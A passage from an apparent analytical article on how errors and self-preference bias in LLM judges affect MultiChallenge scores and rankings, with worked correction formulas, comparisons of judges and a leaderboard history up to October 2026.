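The false-fail rate is the share of good answers that the judge fails, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad answers that it passes. The first half of the formula counts the good answers that the judge passes, and the second half adds the bad ones that it passes.

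In 2025, GPT-4o as judge failed about 13% of good answers and passed about 4% of bad ones. At those rates, a model that truly passes 65% of the 273 tasks would score 58%. The judge would fail 23 of its 177 good answers and pass 4 of its 96 bad ones, leaving it with 158 passes.

If the true pass rate were 23%, the same judge would report almost exactly 23%, because the few good answers it wrongly failed would balance the bad ones it wrongly passed. It would overstate lower pass rates and understate higher ones, and even a perfect model could score only 87%. This explains how the average score in 2025 could be nearly right even though the judge was much more likely to fail a good answer than to pass a bad one.

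If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly fails fewer answers, the change of judge will have raised the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. The model in the example could have gained up to seven points without answering any better. Some of the apparent progress between the original and updated versions may come from the change of judge, in addition to any effect of the revised questions.

Lee and colleagues also turn the formula round, so that anyone who knows the two error rates can estimate the true pass rate:

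true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

For the score of 58%, this gives (0.58 − 0.04) ÷ 0.83, which is 65% again. The error rates must come from a sample that people have graded, and a small sample makes the corrected score uncertain. Without published error rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside Scale AI can apply the correction to the current ranking.

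An agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge tends to be too strict or too lenient. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian test of models' memory for facts about a user, a linguist examined the mistakes of two judges with similar error rates. Of the mistakes that changed a verdict between right and wrong, POLLUX was too strict in 37 cases and too lenient in 21, while DeepSeek-R1 was too strict in 11 and too lenient in 36. Replacing one judge with the other would have shifted the scores noticeably but left overall agreement about the same.

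### When errors change the order of models

With an error rate of 6%, the judge could misgrade about 16 of a model's 273 answers. That is more than twice the gap between first and third place in the February ranking, where the top three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, were within 2.5 points of each other, or about seven tasks.

Most of those mistakes cancel out. Within one model's score, a false pass offsets a false fail. If the judge makes about as many mistakes in the same direction for two models, the gap between their scores barely changes. Collot and colleagues show that a judge with the same rates of false passes and false fails for every model shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order, apart from chance. Each gap is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two rates. With the 2025 rates, that is 0.83, so a true gap of 2.5 points would appear as 2.1.

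The 2025 results show how well this works in practice. The numbers of passes in the table are worked out from the published percentages.

| Model | Passes, human raters | Passes, GPT-4o as judge | Category average, human raters | Category average, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 115 | 118 | 41.42 | 42.75 |
| o1-preview | 104 | 98 | 37.23 | 35.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54 | 57 | 19.96 | 21.30 |
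| Llama 3.1 405B | 42 | 45 | 14.92 | 16.50 |
| Mistral Large | 38 | 33 | 14.63 | 13.32 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 30 | 12.52 | 12.90 |

The judge made about 16 mistakes per model, but its total for each model was within six passes of the human raters' total, and the six models ranked in the same order. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues take this as support for their method, and it does support the method for models whose scores are this far apart.

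The gaps between models were less stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led o1-preview by 4.2 points according to people and by 7.0 according to the judge. Llama led Mistral Large by 0.3 points according to people and by 3.2 according to the judge. Both gaps grew by almost three points, which is more than the spread among the top three models in February 2026. Both shifts happened to favour the model that was already ahead. A shift of the same size in the other direction would have put Mistral Large above Llama.

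Chance could easily produce such shifts. If the 2025 judge made its mistakes independently on two models that each truly passed 65% of tasks, the measured gap between them would typically be off by about seven tasks, or 2.5 points. The actual error is probably smaller, because two models often give similar answers to the same task and receive the same wrong verdict. A more accurate judge would reduce it further.

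Averaging over more answers would reduce chance errors, but not a judge's tendency to grade one model's answers more harshly than another's. Suppose model A truly passes 65% of tasks and model B 63%, and the judge wrongly passes 4% of each model's bad answers. If it wrongly fails 13% of A's good answers but only 9% of B's, A scores 58.0 and B scores 58.8, so the better model ranks second.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger reversal with real models. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges rated it 11.5 and 12.7 points less accurate. Those judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the result is little evidence about a judge as good as MultiChallenge's. The mathematics results are more relevant because the judges were better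 there, though still far from the 2025 standard. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, but the judges reported a gap of about four points.

The error rate of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could differ between models on MultiChallenge for several reasons. It may be more likely to overlook a forbidden film or ingredient in a longer answer. It may also favour models from its own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 53.62 on MultiChallenge, well below the leaders, so a similar pattern would bring the top scores closer together. The rubric question should weaken this effect, since the judge doesn't have to solve the task to check the answer.

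Fiedler recommends that evaluators report a judge's error rates separately for each model they compare. When scores are close, people could also grade the leading models' answers directly. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, includes a small check of this kind. After people corrected the judge's mistakes on 50 images from five models, the leader stayed first and no model moved by more than one place, but a different model came second. On MultiChallenge, people would have to grade 819 answers to cover the top three models, half as many as Scale AI's raters graded for the original paper.

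## Comparisons of different judges

In April 2025, about ten months before Scale AI replaced GPT-4o as the judge, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gave MultiChallenge scores for eight of the company's models under two judges. One was GPT-4o, and the other was o3-mini, a small model that reasons step by step before it answers. Every model scored higher with o3-mini, by nine points on average.

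| Model | Score, GPT-4o as judge | Score, o3-mini as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.9 | 52.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8 | 50.1 | 6.3 |
| o3-mini | 39.9 | 50.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8 | 42.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 39.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3 | 25.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0 | 31.1 | 16.1 |

Two pairs of models next to each other in the ranking switched places when o3-mini was the judge. GPT-4.5 fell behind o3-mini itself, but only by 0.1 points, which means little. The other change was large, with GPT-4.1 nano going from 5.3 points behind GPT-4o mini to 5.5 points ahead.

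Changing the judge altered some gaps between models considerably, even where their order stayed the same. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as 10.5 points better than GPT-4o on this test, based on the GPT-4o judge's scores. With o3-mini as the judge, the lead was only 6.3 points. OpenAI considered o3-mini the better judge, so by its own assessment the smaller lead is more accurate. It also published the GPT-4o scores to stay consistent with Scale AI's ranking.

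In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores model responses" and that o3-mini was significantly more accurate on samples its staff had inspected. It didn't give the sample size or error rates, or say whether both judges graded the same answers. If the models generated new answers for the second judge, chance explains part of the difference between each model's two scores, though it is unlikely to have raised all eight scores.

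If both judges graded the same answers and o3-mini was always right, GPT-4o must have failed at least 13% of GPT-4.5's good answers (6.3 of every 50.1), which matches its false-fail rate in Scale AI's comparison with human raters. The minimum is between 15% and 30% for six of the other models and 52% for GPT-4.1 nano. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o failed more than half of one model's good answers. More likely, o3-mini passed some bad ones, or the two scores come from different runs. The 16.1-point gap between GPT-4.1 nano's scores corresponds to about 44 of the 273 tasks, few enough for a person to read the answers and find out.

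### GPT-5's two scores

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 69.6% for GPT-5, with o3-mini as the only judge. In Scale AI's updated ranking, GPT-5 has 63.19. It would be easy to conclude that the update made the test harder, or that OpenAI had flattered its own model. But the two figures differ in too many ways:

- OpenAI used o3-mini as the judge, and Scale AI used Gemini 2.5 Pro.
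- OpenAI used the original questions. Scale AI had revised 54 of them and seems to have changed the category sizes.
- OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model think for longer before answering. Scale AI may have used a different setting.
- OpenAI did not say how many runs it made, or whether its percentage is the category average or the share of all tasks passed.

GPT-5 scored 6.4 points lower on the updated version of MultiChallenge. The revised questions should, if anything, have raised its score, because the original ones probably caused more false fails than false passes. The score may have dropped because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stricter judge than o3-mini, or because Scale AI ran GPT-5 with less reasoning. Scale AI could distinguish between these explanations by having both judges grade the same set of GPT-5's answers.

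### Three judges, one set of answers

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares different judges on another test, ComplexIF, which consists mostly of conversations in which the user sets several requirements for the final answer. The part that needs a judge has 1,471 tasks with about seven yes-or-no questions each, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. A program checks a fifth of the questions, and the judge answers the rest.

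Xu and colleagues saved the answers of 14 models and had three judges grade them: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which anyone can download. Since all three graded the same answers, any difference in the scores comes from the judges. The table shows the average pass rate and the results for four of the models.

| Judge | Average of 14 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5 4B |
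|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1 | 82.0 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2 | 73.3 | 68.1 | 71.7 | 48.0 |

A model's score varied by 5.0 to 8.7 points depending on the judge. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. These correlations offer only limited reassurance, because the 14 models' average scores range from 53% to 76.5%, and any reasonable judge will put models that far apart in the right order. Some models with close scores changed places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.8 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, but 3.6 points behind when GPT-5.5 was. The top three models in MultiChallenge's February ranking were similarly close, so a different judge could plausibly have reordered them.

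Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge overall, especially towards itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it scored about eight points above the average of the other two judges. For the remaining twelve models, the difference was between 2.1 and 6.6 points. This may be favouritism, but Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks and their questions, and the two Claude models may simply interpret the questions in the same way. Xu and colleagues tested only GPT-OSS 120B for favouring its own answers and found no clear sign of it. They did find that GPT-OSS 120B scored weak models higher and strong models lower than the other judges did.

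The judges agreed less well on single questions than on the ranking. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the questions they graded, about the same as the raw agreement between GPT-4o and people on MultiChallenge in 2025. But about 90% of the verdicts in ComplexIF were passes, so two judges would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64, compared with roughly 0.83 for GPT-4o and the human raters.

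The seven-point difference between the strictest and most lenient judges in ComplexIF would probably be smaller on MultiChallenge, which has only one question per task. A ComplexIF task has five or six on average, and an answer must pass all of them, so small differences in leniency add up. On MultiChallenge, two judges that disagree on 7% of the answers can differ by at most seven points, and by less if the disagreements go both ways. If GPT-4o and o3-mini graded the same answers for OpenAI's table, they must therefore have disagreed on at least 9% of them on average, more than any two judges in ComplexIF.

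### Stable rankings with unstable margins

A model can rank first under every judge but have almost no lead under some of them. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that the company T-Tech runs on its own servers for more than 200 internal applications. They compared it with other models on requests from those applications. For some kinds of request, the judge compares two answers side by side, so the scores are not simple pass rates.

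The main results used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The authors then had three more judges grade the same stored answers. T-Tech's model came first with all four, but its lead over Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times its size, was 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V3 and no more than 0.6 with any of the others. The same three models took the top three places with every judge. An older T-Tech model in its reasoning mode was fourth with DeepSeek-V3 and sixth with each of the other judges.

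DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the extra judges, gave the seven entries an average of 54.8, compared with 63.0 from the original judge, the earlier DeepSeek-V3. The two judges from other companies, GLM-4.6 and Mistral Large 3, were much closer to the original, with averages of 64.4 and 60.3. Updating a judge to the next version can therefore change scores more than switching to another company's model, so a developer who names only the judge's family omits important information.

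### Why a higher score doesn't make a judge right

None of these comparisons shows which judge is right. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are good. Judge A passes 40 answers, all of them good, so it makes 10 mistakes. Judge B passes 50, but only 35 of them are good, so it wrongly passes 15 answers and wrongly fails another 15. Judge B's pass rate is exactly correct, but it makes three times as many mistakes as Judge A. Someone who saw only the two pass rates could not tell this case from one in which Judge B made no mistakes.

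Xu and colleagues average the scores of three judges, which reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks but keeps the mistakes that all three share. Adding more judges therefore doesn't show which verdicts are correct. People have to grade some of the answers to find that out.

The gaps between models' scores offer weak evidence of a judge's accuracy. Collot and colleagues showed that mistakes spread evenly across models shrink these gaps, so a judge that produces small gaps may be less accurate. In ComplexIF, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Qwen3.5 4B by 23.7 points with GPT-5.5 as judge, by 20.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 15.5 with GPT-OSS 120B. This suggests that GPT-OSS 120B was the least accurate of the three. The evidence is weak because a judge's error rates may differ from one model to another, as they apparently did for GPT-4.1 nano in OpenAI's table, if both judges saw the same answers.

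### Which published scores can be compared

Developers used at least four judges to produce the MultiChallenge scores they published in 2025 and 2026. The table groups these scores by judge and test version.

| Source | Version of the test | Judge | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, January 2025 | Original | GPT-4o | The six used for selection, and some others |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Original | GPT-4o | 8 OpenAI models |
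| OpenAI, April and August 2025 | Original | o3-mini | 13 OpenAI models |
| Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026 | 273 tasks, probably the original | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | T-Tech and Qwen models |
| Scale Labs, from February 2026 | Updated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 models at first |

Scores in the same row are broadly comparable. Scores in the first two rows are nearly comparable with each other, because both use the same questions and a judge called GPT-4o. However, the judge versions may differ, since OpenAI gave the date of the GPT-4o version it tested (November 2024) but not of the one that graded the answers. Differences of a few points between these two rows therefore mean little.

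The third row is the most useful for following OpenAI's progress in 2025. The scores of the three GPT-4.1 models are identical in the April and August announcements, which suggests that OpenAI kept the same set-up. With o3-mini as judge, GPT-4.1 scored 46.2, o4-mini 57.5, o3 60.4 and GPT-5 69.6. The gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 was 23.4 points. Measured from GPT-4.1's advertised score of 38.3, the gain would appear to be 31.3 points, but a quarter of that would come from the change of judge.

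Scores from different rows are not always comparable. Tsymboi and colleagues report a score of 43.6 for Qwen3-235B on the English test, slightly below the 46.2 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1. Because the gap is small and the scores come from different judges, it is almost no evidence of which model is better. Tsymboi and colleagues also translated the test into Russian and used the same judge for both languages, so their comparison between languages is much more reliable.

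OpenAI has since advised against directly comparing the safety scores in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) with those in earlier reports, because graders, datasets and other details change over time. The report's comparison table gives results for the latest versions of OpenAI's earlier models, and these results may differ slightly from the scores published at launch.

### The withdrawal of Gemini 2.5 Pro

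Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro through the Gemini API, Google's main service for developers, have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, a model Google released in September. On 18 September, Google had limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, but wrote that they were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. On 2 November, it announced that it was withdrawing Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such notices.

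Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, has a separate retirement schedule. Its *model versions* page listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A request for a retired model there typically returns an error, which is better for a benchmark than automatic rerouting because someone will notice. With rerouting, a simple scoring program could keep running and record verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash under the name of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other programs might break because the newer model doesn't accept some of the old settings.

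It is unclear which service Scale AI uses to run its judge, or whether it has chosen a replacement. The scores Scale Labs listed in October predate the rerouting. If Scale AI grades new models with a new judge and keeps the old scores, the ranking will mix two scoring scales. In October, first and second place were 3.25 points apart, less than the smallest change in OpenAI's table.

Scale AI could avoid this by having the new judge regrade every model's answers, if it has saved them. It can't always generate new answers, because the tested models become unavailable too. Google shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, the month after Gemini 3 Pro topped the updated ranking. Gemini 4 Argon ranked second in October, but from 15 December, only two months after its release, requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon.

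Researchers can no longer run the old judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, through the Gemini API. If Scale AI has kept that judge's verdicts together with the answers, people could still grade a sample of the answers to estimate how often the judge was wrong. Comparing those verdicts with a new judge's would also show how far the two differ. Outsiders can do neither unless Scale AI publishes the records.

A judge that anyone can download would avoid the problem, since a saved copy doesn't change. But it might be less accurate. In ComplexIF, the downloadable model GPT-OSS 120B separated strong models from weak ones less clearly than either commercial judge.

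## Experiments on whether judges favour their own family

When Scale AI published the updated ranking, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first, 2.26 points ahead of GPT-5.1, and the judge was another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Language models that act as judges often overrate their own answers, and sometimes those of related models, a tendency called self-preference bias. Gupta and Siegel do not report checking for it, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other tests.

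### Telling favouritism from quality

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply write good answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time. The figure was 50.0% when Llama was the judge and 54.5% when three other models voted together. Compared with Llama, Qwen looks biased, but by the three models' vote it slightly underrated its own answers.

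Measuring the bias therefore requires an outside reference verdict, and a vote among models is an imperfect one. In a sample of 100 comparisons, the vote matched people's choices 74 times. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem on two tests by using requirements that a program can check. In IFEval, a test of instruction following, a requirement might be to use no commas. In LiveCodeBench, a program runs the model's code and records which tests it passes. The judge answers the same yes-or-no questions without seeing the program's results, so if it answers yes where the program found a failure, the judge is certainly wrong.

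They then calculated a ratio for each judge:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

The false-pass rate is the share of failed requirements that the judge marks as met. The ratio is 1 if the judge is equally lenient towards its own answers and other models' answers. A second version of the ratio replaces the judge's own answers with those of other models in its family. That version is closer to MultiChallenge, where Gemini 2.5 Pro graded a newer Gemini model.

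### Results for yes-or-no questions

Twelve models from five families answered the tasks and judged each other's answers. They included Google's small Gemma models but no Gemini model. GPT-5 had the highest ratio for its own answers on all three tests in the study. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and its last column shows how GPT-5 judged GPT-OSS 120B, a model from the same family.

| Test | False passes, GPT-5's own answers | False passes, unrelated models | Ratio, own answers | Ratio, GPT-OSS 120B |
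|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) | 11.91 (9.89 to 14.29) |
| IFEval (instructions) | 21.9% (7 of 32) | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 1.16 (0.63 to 1.75) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 8.3% (998 of 12,054) | 5.4% | 1.54 (1.44 to 1.64) | 1.37 (1.31 to 1.44) |

GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate, but overall accuracy says little about this bias. Only 337 of the roughly 70,000 verdicts were on tests that GPT-5's own code failed, so even a very high error rate on those tests barely changed overall accuracy. For the same reason, a ratio of 20 had a modest effect on the score. The 128 false passes raised GPT-5's pass rate by 2.3 points, while an unrelated model gained about 0.4 points on average.

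Strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge might miss. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed. The ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the other model, though with wide intervals. A likely reason is that GPT-5 has to work out what the code does before judging it, and can miss a bug by repeating the misunderstanding that caused it.

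A question about nuts in a recipe is more like IFEval's question about commas, and the evidence of favouritism on IFEval is much weaker. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. GPT-5's interval includes 1 because it had failed only 32 requirements. But some MultiChallenge tasks depend on knowledge that related models may share. If Gemini 3 Pro recommended a film because it had the wrong age rating, Gemini 2.5 Pro might well share the error and pass the answer.

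HealthBench has no program to supply the correct verdicts, so a majority vote of five models was used instead. Compared with that vote, and after allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. Gemma 3 4B was a poor judge in general, overrating about half of all the failures it graded, whichever model had written the answer. Both Llama judges and both Claude judges had ratios below 1 for their own answers. Self-preference is therefore common but not universal, and the results for one judge can't be assumed to apply to another.

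Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality and found that the more capable models were often no less biased. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help decide which answers were equally good but did not test it for bias. Longer reasoning didn't reduce bias in the IFEval experiments either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high reasoning effort, although its accuracy also rose, from 84% to 92%.

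### Gemini models as judges

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured its own image captions in one experiment. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was in general, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own captions 2.64 standard deviations above the average rating those captions received when the judges had human-written captions to refer to, and 1.84 above when they did not. For GPT-4o, MultiChallenge's previous judge, the figures were 0.55 and 1.08. These figures don't show how many points a judge added to its own captions, because even a small difference would look large if the other judges agreed closely.

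*MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a test of whether models understand South Asian memes, comes closer to Scale AI's situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded several other Gemini models but never itself, and human ratings supported the high scores it gave them. The researchers found no sign that it favoured its family. Its ranking of nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.92, compared with 0.98 for a judge from Alibaba. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers on a scale instead of passing or failing them, and a bias of a point or two might not change a ranking of nine models.

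Unlike those two experiments, *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used yes-or-no questions about text. As on MultiChallenge, the judge was given the answer and a criterion written by a person, but not the original request. Among judges that reason before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on a measure that combines agreement with experts and even treatment of the models being judged. The answers came from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek models, so the result supports Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy but doesn't show whether it favours its own family.

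Results for other Gemini judges are mixed:

- In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, and GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. Both judges gave Claude Opus 4.5 40%. The audit covered only 150 answers, so the gap corresponds to 12 answers at most.
- In *UXBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own answers to those of three rivals more than 74% of the time. Without a reference verdict, some or all of this could be down to quality.
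- In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 rated the Gemini system's accuracy at 0.90 and GPT-5.4 rated it at 0.85. When they rated the quality of descriptions, Gemini 3.1 was more generous than GPT-5.4 to Gemini, but slightly more generous still to the GPT and Claude systems.
- In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged its own answers to be more sycophantic than DeepSeek V3 did. All the answers came from Gemini models, so a judge that was strict with everyone would have produced the same result.

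*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), also included two Gemini models among its judges. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers with their authorship hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The difference was 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.24 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations of two to eight turns, the average was smaller, at about 0.6 positions, and did not clearly depend on length.

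Judges also ranked their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so they can't tell whether a judge also favours its sibling's. I think the numbers suggest that it does. Each family had two judges, so if each judge had favoured only its own answers, averaging in the sibling's neutral rankings would have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6.

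This study uses the other models' opinion as its reference because the physicians' review is unfinished. Its side-by-side ranking may also overstate how much judges would favour their own family on a test like MultiChallenge. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a question.

There is also evidence that the bias can disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's selections. The elements were ready-made sentences, so a judge could not respond to a familiar writing style. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its own selections 0.21 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across the judges, the preference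 disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar ratings. Style may cause much of the bias, since Chen and colleagues found that rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced it. The bias could therefore still affect MultiChallenge, where the judge reads ordinary prose.

### Panels of judges and disputed questions

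One remedy is to have several models judge each answer and take the majority verdict. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest model in each of their five families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.18 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the reductions on that test was statistically clear.

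Voting reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, partly because the judges shared mistakes. They agreed more often than chance would predict, even on requirements that every model had failed, where two judges who both pass an answer are making the same mistake. The accuracy of the judges mattered more than the number of model families they came from. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with three mediocre judges could therefore make MultiChallenge less reliable, even if it reduced family bias.

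Dropping questions on which the judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference on IFEval. Scale AI's revision of 54 ambiguous tasks may have had a similar effect, since a clearer question leaves less room for a judge's preferences. Gupta and Siegel do not claim this benefit.

### From a ratio to points on MultiChallenge

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly passes 6% of bad answers from Gemini models and 4% of bad answers from other models. The ratio is 1.5, about the same as GPT-5's for its own answers on IFEval and HealthBench. If 35% of a Gemini model's answers deserve to fail, the extra false passes add:

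35% × (6% − 4%) = 0.7 points

That is about two of 273 tasks, and less than a third of the 2.26-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. To account for the whole gap, the judge would have to pass about 10.5% of Gemini's bad answers, a ratio of 2.6.

However, the ratio leaves out false fails, which can matter more for strong models because most of their answers are good. If the same judge wrongly failed 3% of good Gemini answers and 5% of good answers from others, Gemini would gain another 1.3 points (65% × 2%). Together, the two effects would add 2.0 points, almost the whole gap. They can also work against each other. On HealthBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.37 for GPT-OSS 120B but scored it 1.5 points lower, relative to how it treated the average model.

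### Evidence from MultiChallenge itself

In April 2025, before Gemini became the judge, GPT-4o graded the answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 51.9. Google's models were evidently good at this test without help from a related judge. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was an older model with different competitors, so its lead is weak evidence of whether Gemini 3 Pro was better than GPT-5.1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is more informative. It scores 53.62 on the updated version, where it grades itself, only 1.7 points more than when GPT-4o was the judge. Clearer questions and a judge that wrongly fails fewer answers should have raised its score even without favouritism, so a large bonus from grading itself is unlikely. However, the two scores may come from different releases of the model and different runs, and a stricter judge could have cancelled out a small bonus.

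Since the update, models from Meta and OpenAI have each taken first place under the Gemini judge, which rules out a bias large enough to keep Google on top regardless, but not a bias of a point or two. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol led Gemini 4 Argon by 3.25 points. If the judge had added two points to the Gemini model's score, the true lead would have been 5.25 points and the order the same.

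The evidence makes a large bias unlikely and a small one plausible. To settle the matter, researchers would need the judge's error rate for each model, which Fiedler recommends reporting. They would have to measure it against the verdicts of people who don't know which model wrote each answer. *UniGenBench++* (2025), a test of image generators, includes this kind of check on its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five people answered the same yes-or-no questions as the judge about 120 samples from each of ten models, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names.

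A check with about 95 bad answers per model is too small to detect a small bias. At that size, false-pass rates of 6% and 4% mean about six mistakes and four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Reliably telling the two rates apart would take about 1,900 bad answers from Gemini models and 1,900 from others. With one model in each group, that would mean running the test about 20 times per model.

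Finding out whether the judge's mistakes decided first place in February would be much easier, since people would only have to grade the 546 answers that the top two models gave in one run. They could avoid most of that work by having a judge from a third company grade the same answers and reviewing only the disagreements. If the judges disagreed on 7% of the answers, people would have about 38 to read, but they would miss any mistakes that both judges made.

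## What the leaderboard shows

Gemini 3 Pro was in first place at 65.67 when Gupta and Siegel published their post on 23 March 2026. They asked whether 66 was a "soft ceiling" for current methods or a barrier that the next generation would break. Within three days two models had passed 66, and by October the top score was almost 82.

| Date | Model in first place | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
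| 3 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 65.67 |
| 25 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 69.23 |
| 26 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 71.37 |
| Late April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | 75.52 |
| 22 October 2026 | GPT 6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 81.95 |

The two March dates come from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter on benchmark rankings. The October score comes from Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, which shows the top three models on each test. Muse Spark was still third in October, half a year after it took the lead. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and newer Muse models appear in Scale AI's other rankings but not in this top three, so either they scored below 75.52 or Scale AI hadn't run them on MultiChallenge.

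### The ceiling and the plateau

The evidence for a ceiling was weak even in March. Gupta and Siegel noted that the top three models were within 2.5 points of each other, but two of them were successive releases from OpenAI. They also saw a plateau in OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.1 Thinking had gained only 0.22 points over GPT-5 Thinking. Passing one more conversation in the inference memory category raises the average across categories by that much.

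GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.8 points more than GPT-5.1 Thinking, reaching 69.23, but it was still unclear whether OpenAI had hit a plateau. OpenAI's Pro models use more computation on each answer, and that alone may explain the gain, since o3-pro also leads the ordinary o3 by 5.8 points. GPT 6.1 Sol's lead of 18.5 points over GPT-5.1 Thinking is much harder to explain this way.

Judging errors limit the scores models can reach. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly fails 5% of good answers and wrongly passes 4% of bad ones, a model with GPT 6.1 Sol's score would have failed about 49 of 273 tasks, with about 12 of those failures due to the judge's mistakes. With the 13% false-fail rate of the old judge, GPT-4o, about 33 of the 49 would be mistakes. As models improve, judging errors account for a larger share of their recorded failures and have more effect on the order at the top.

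### How much of the rise comes from the update

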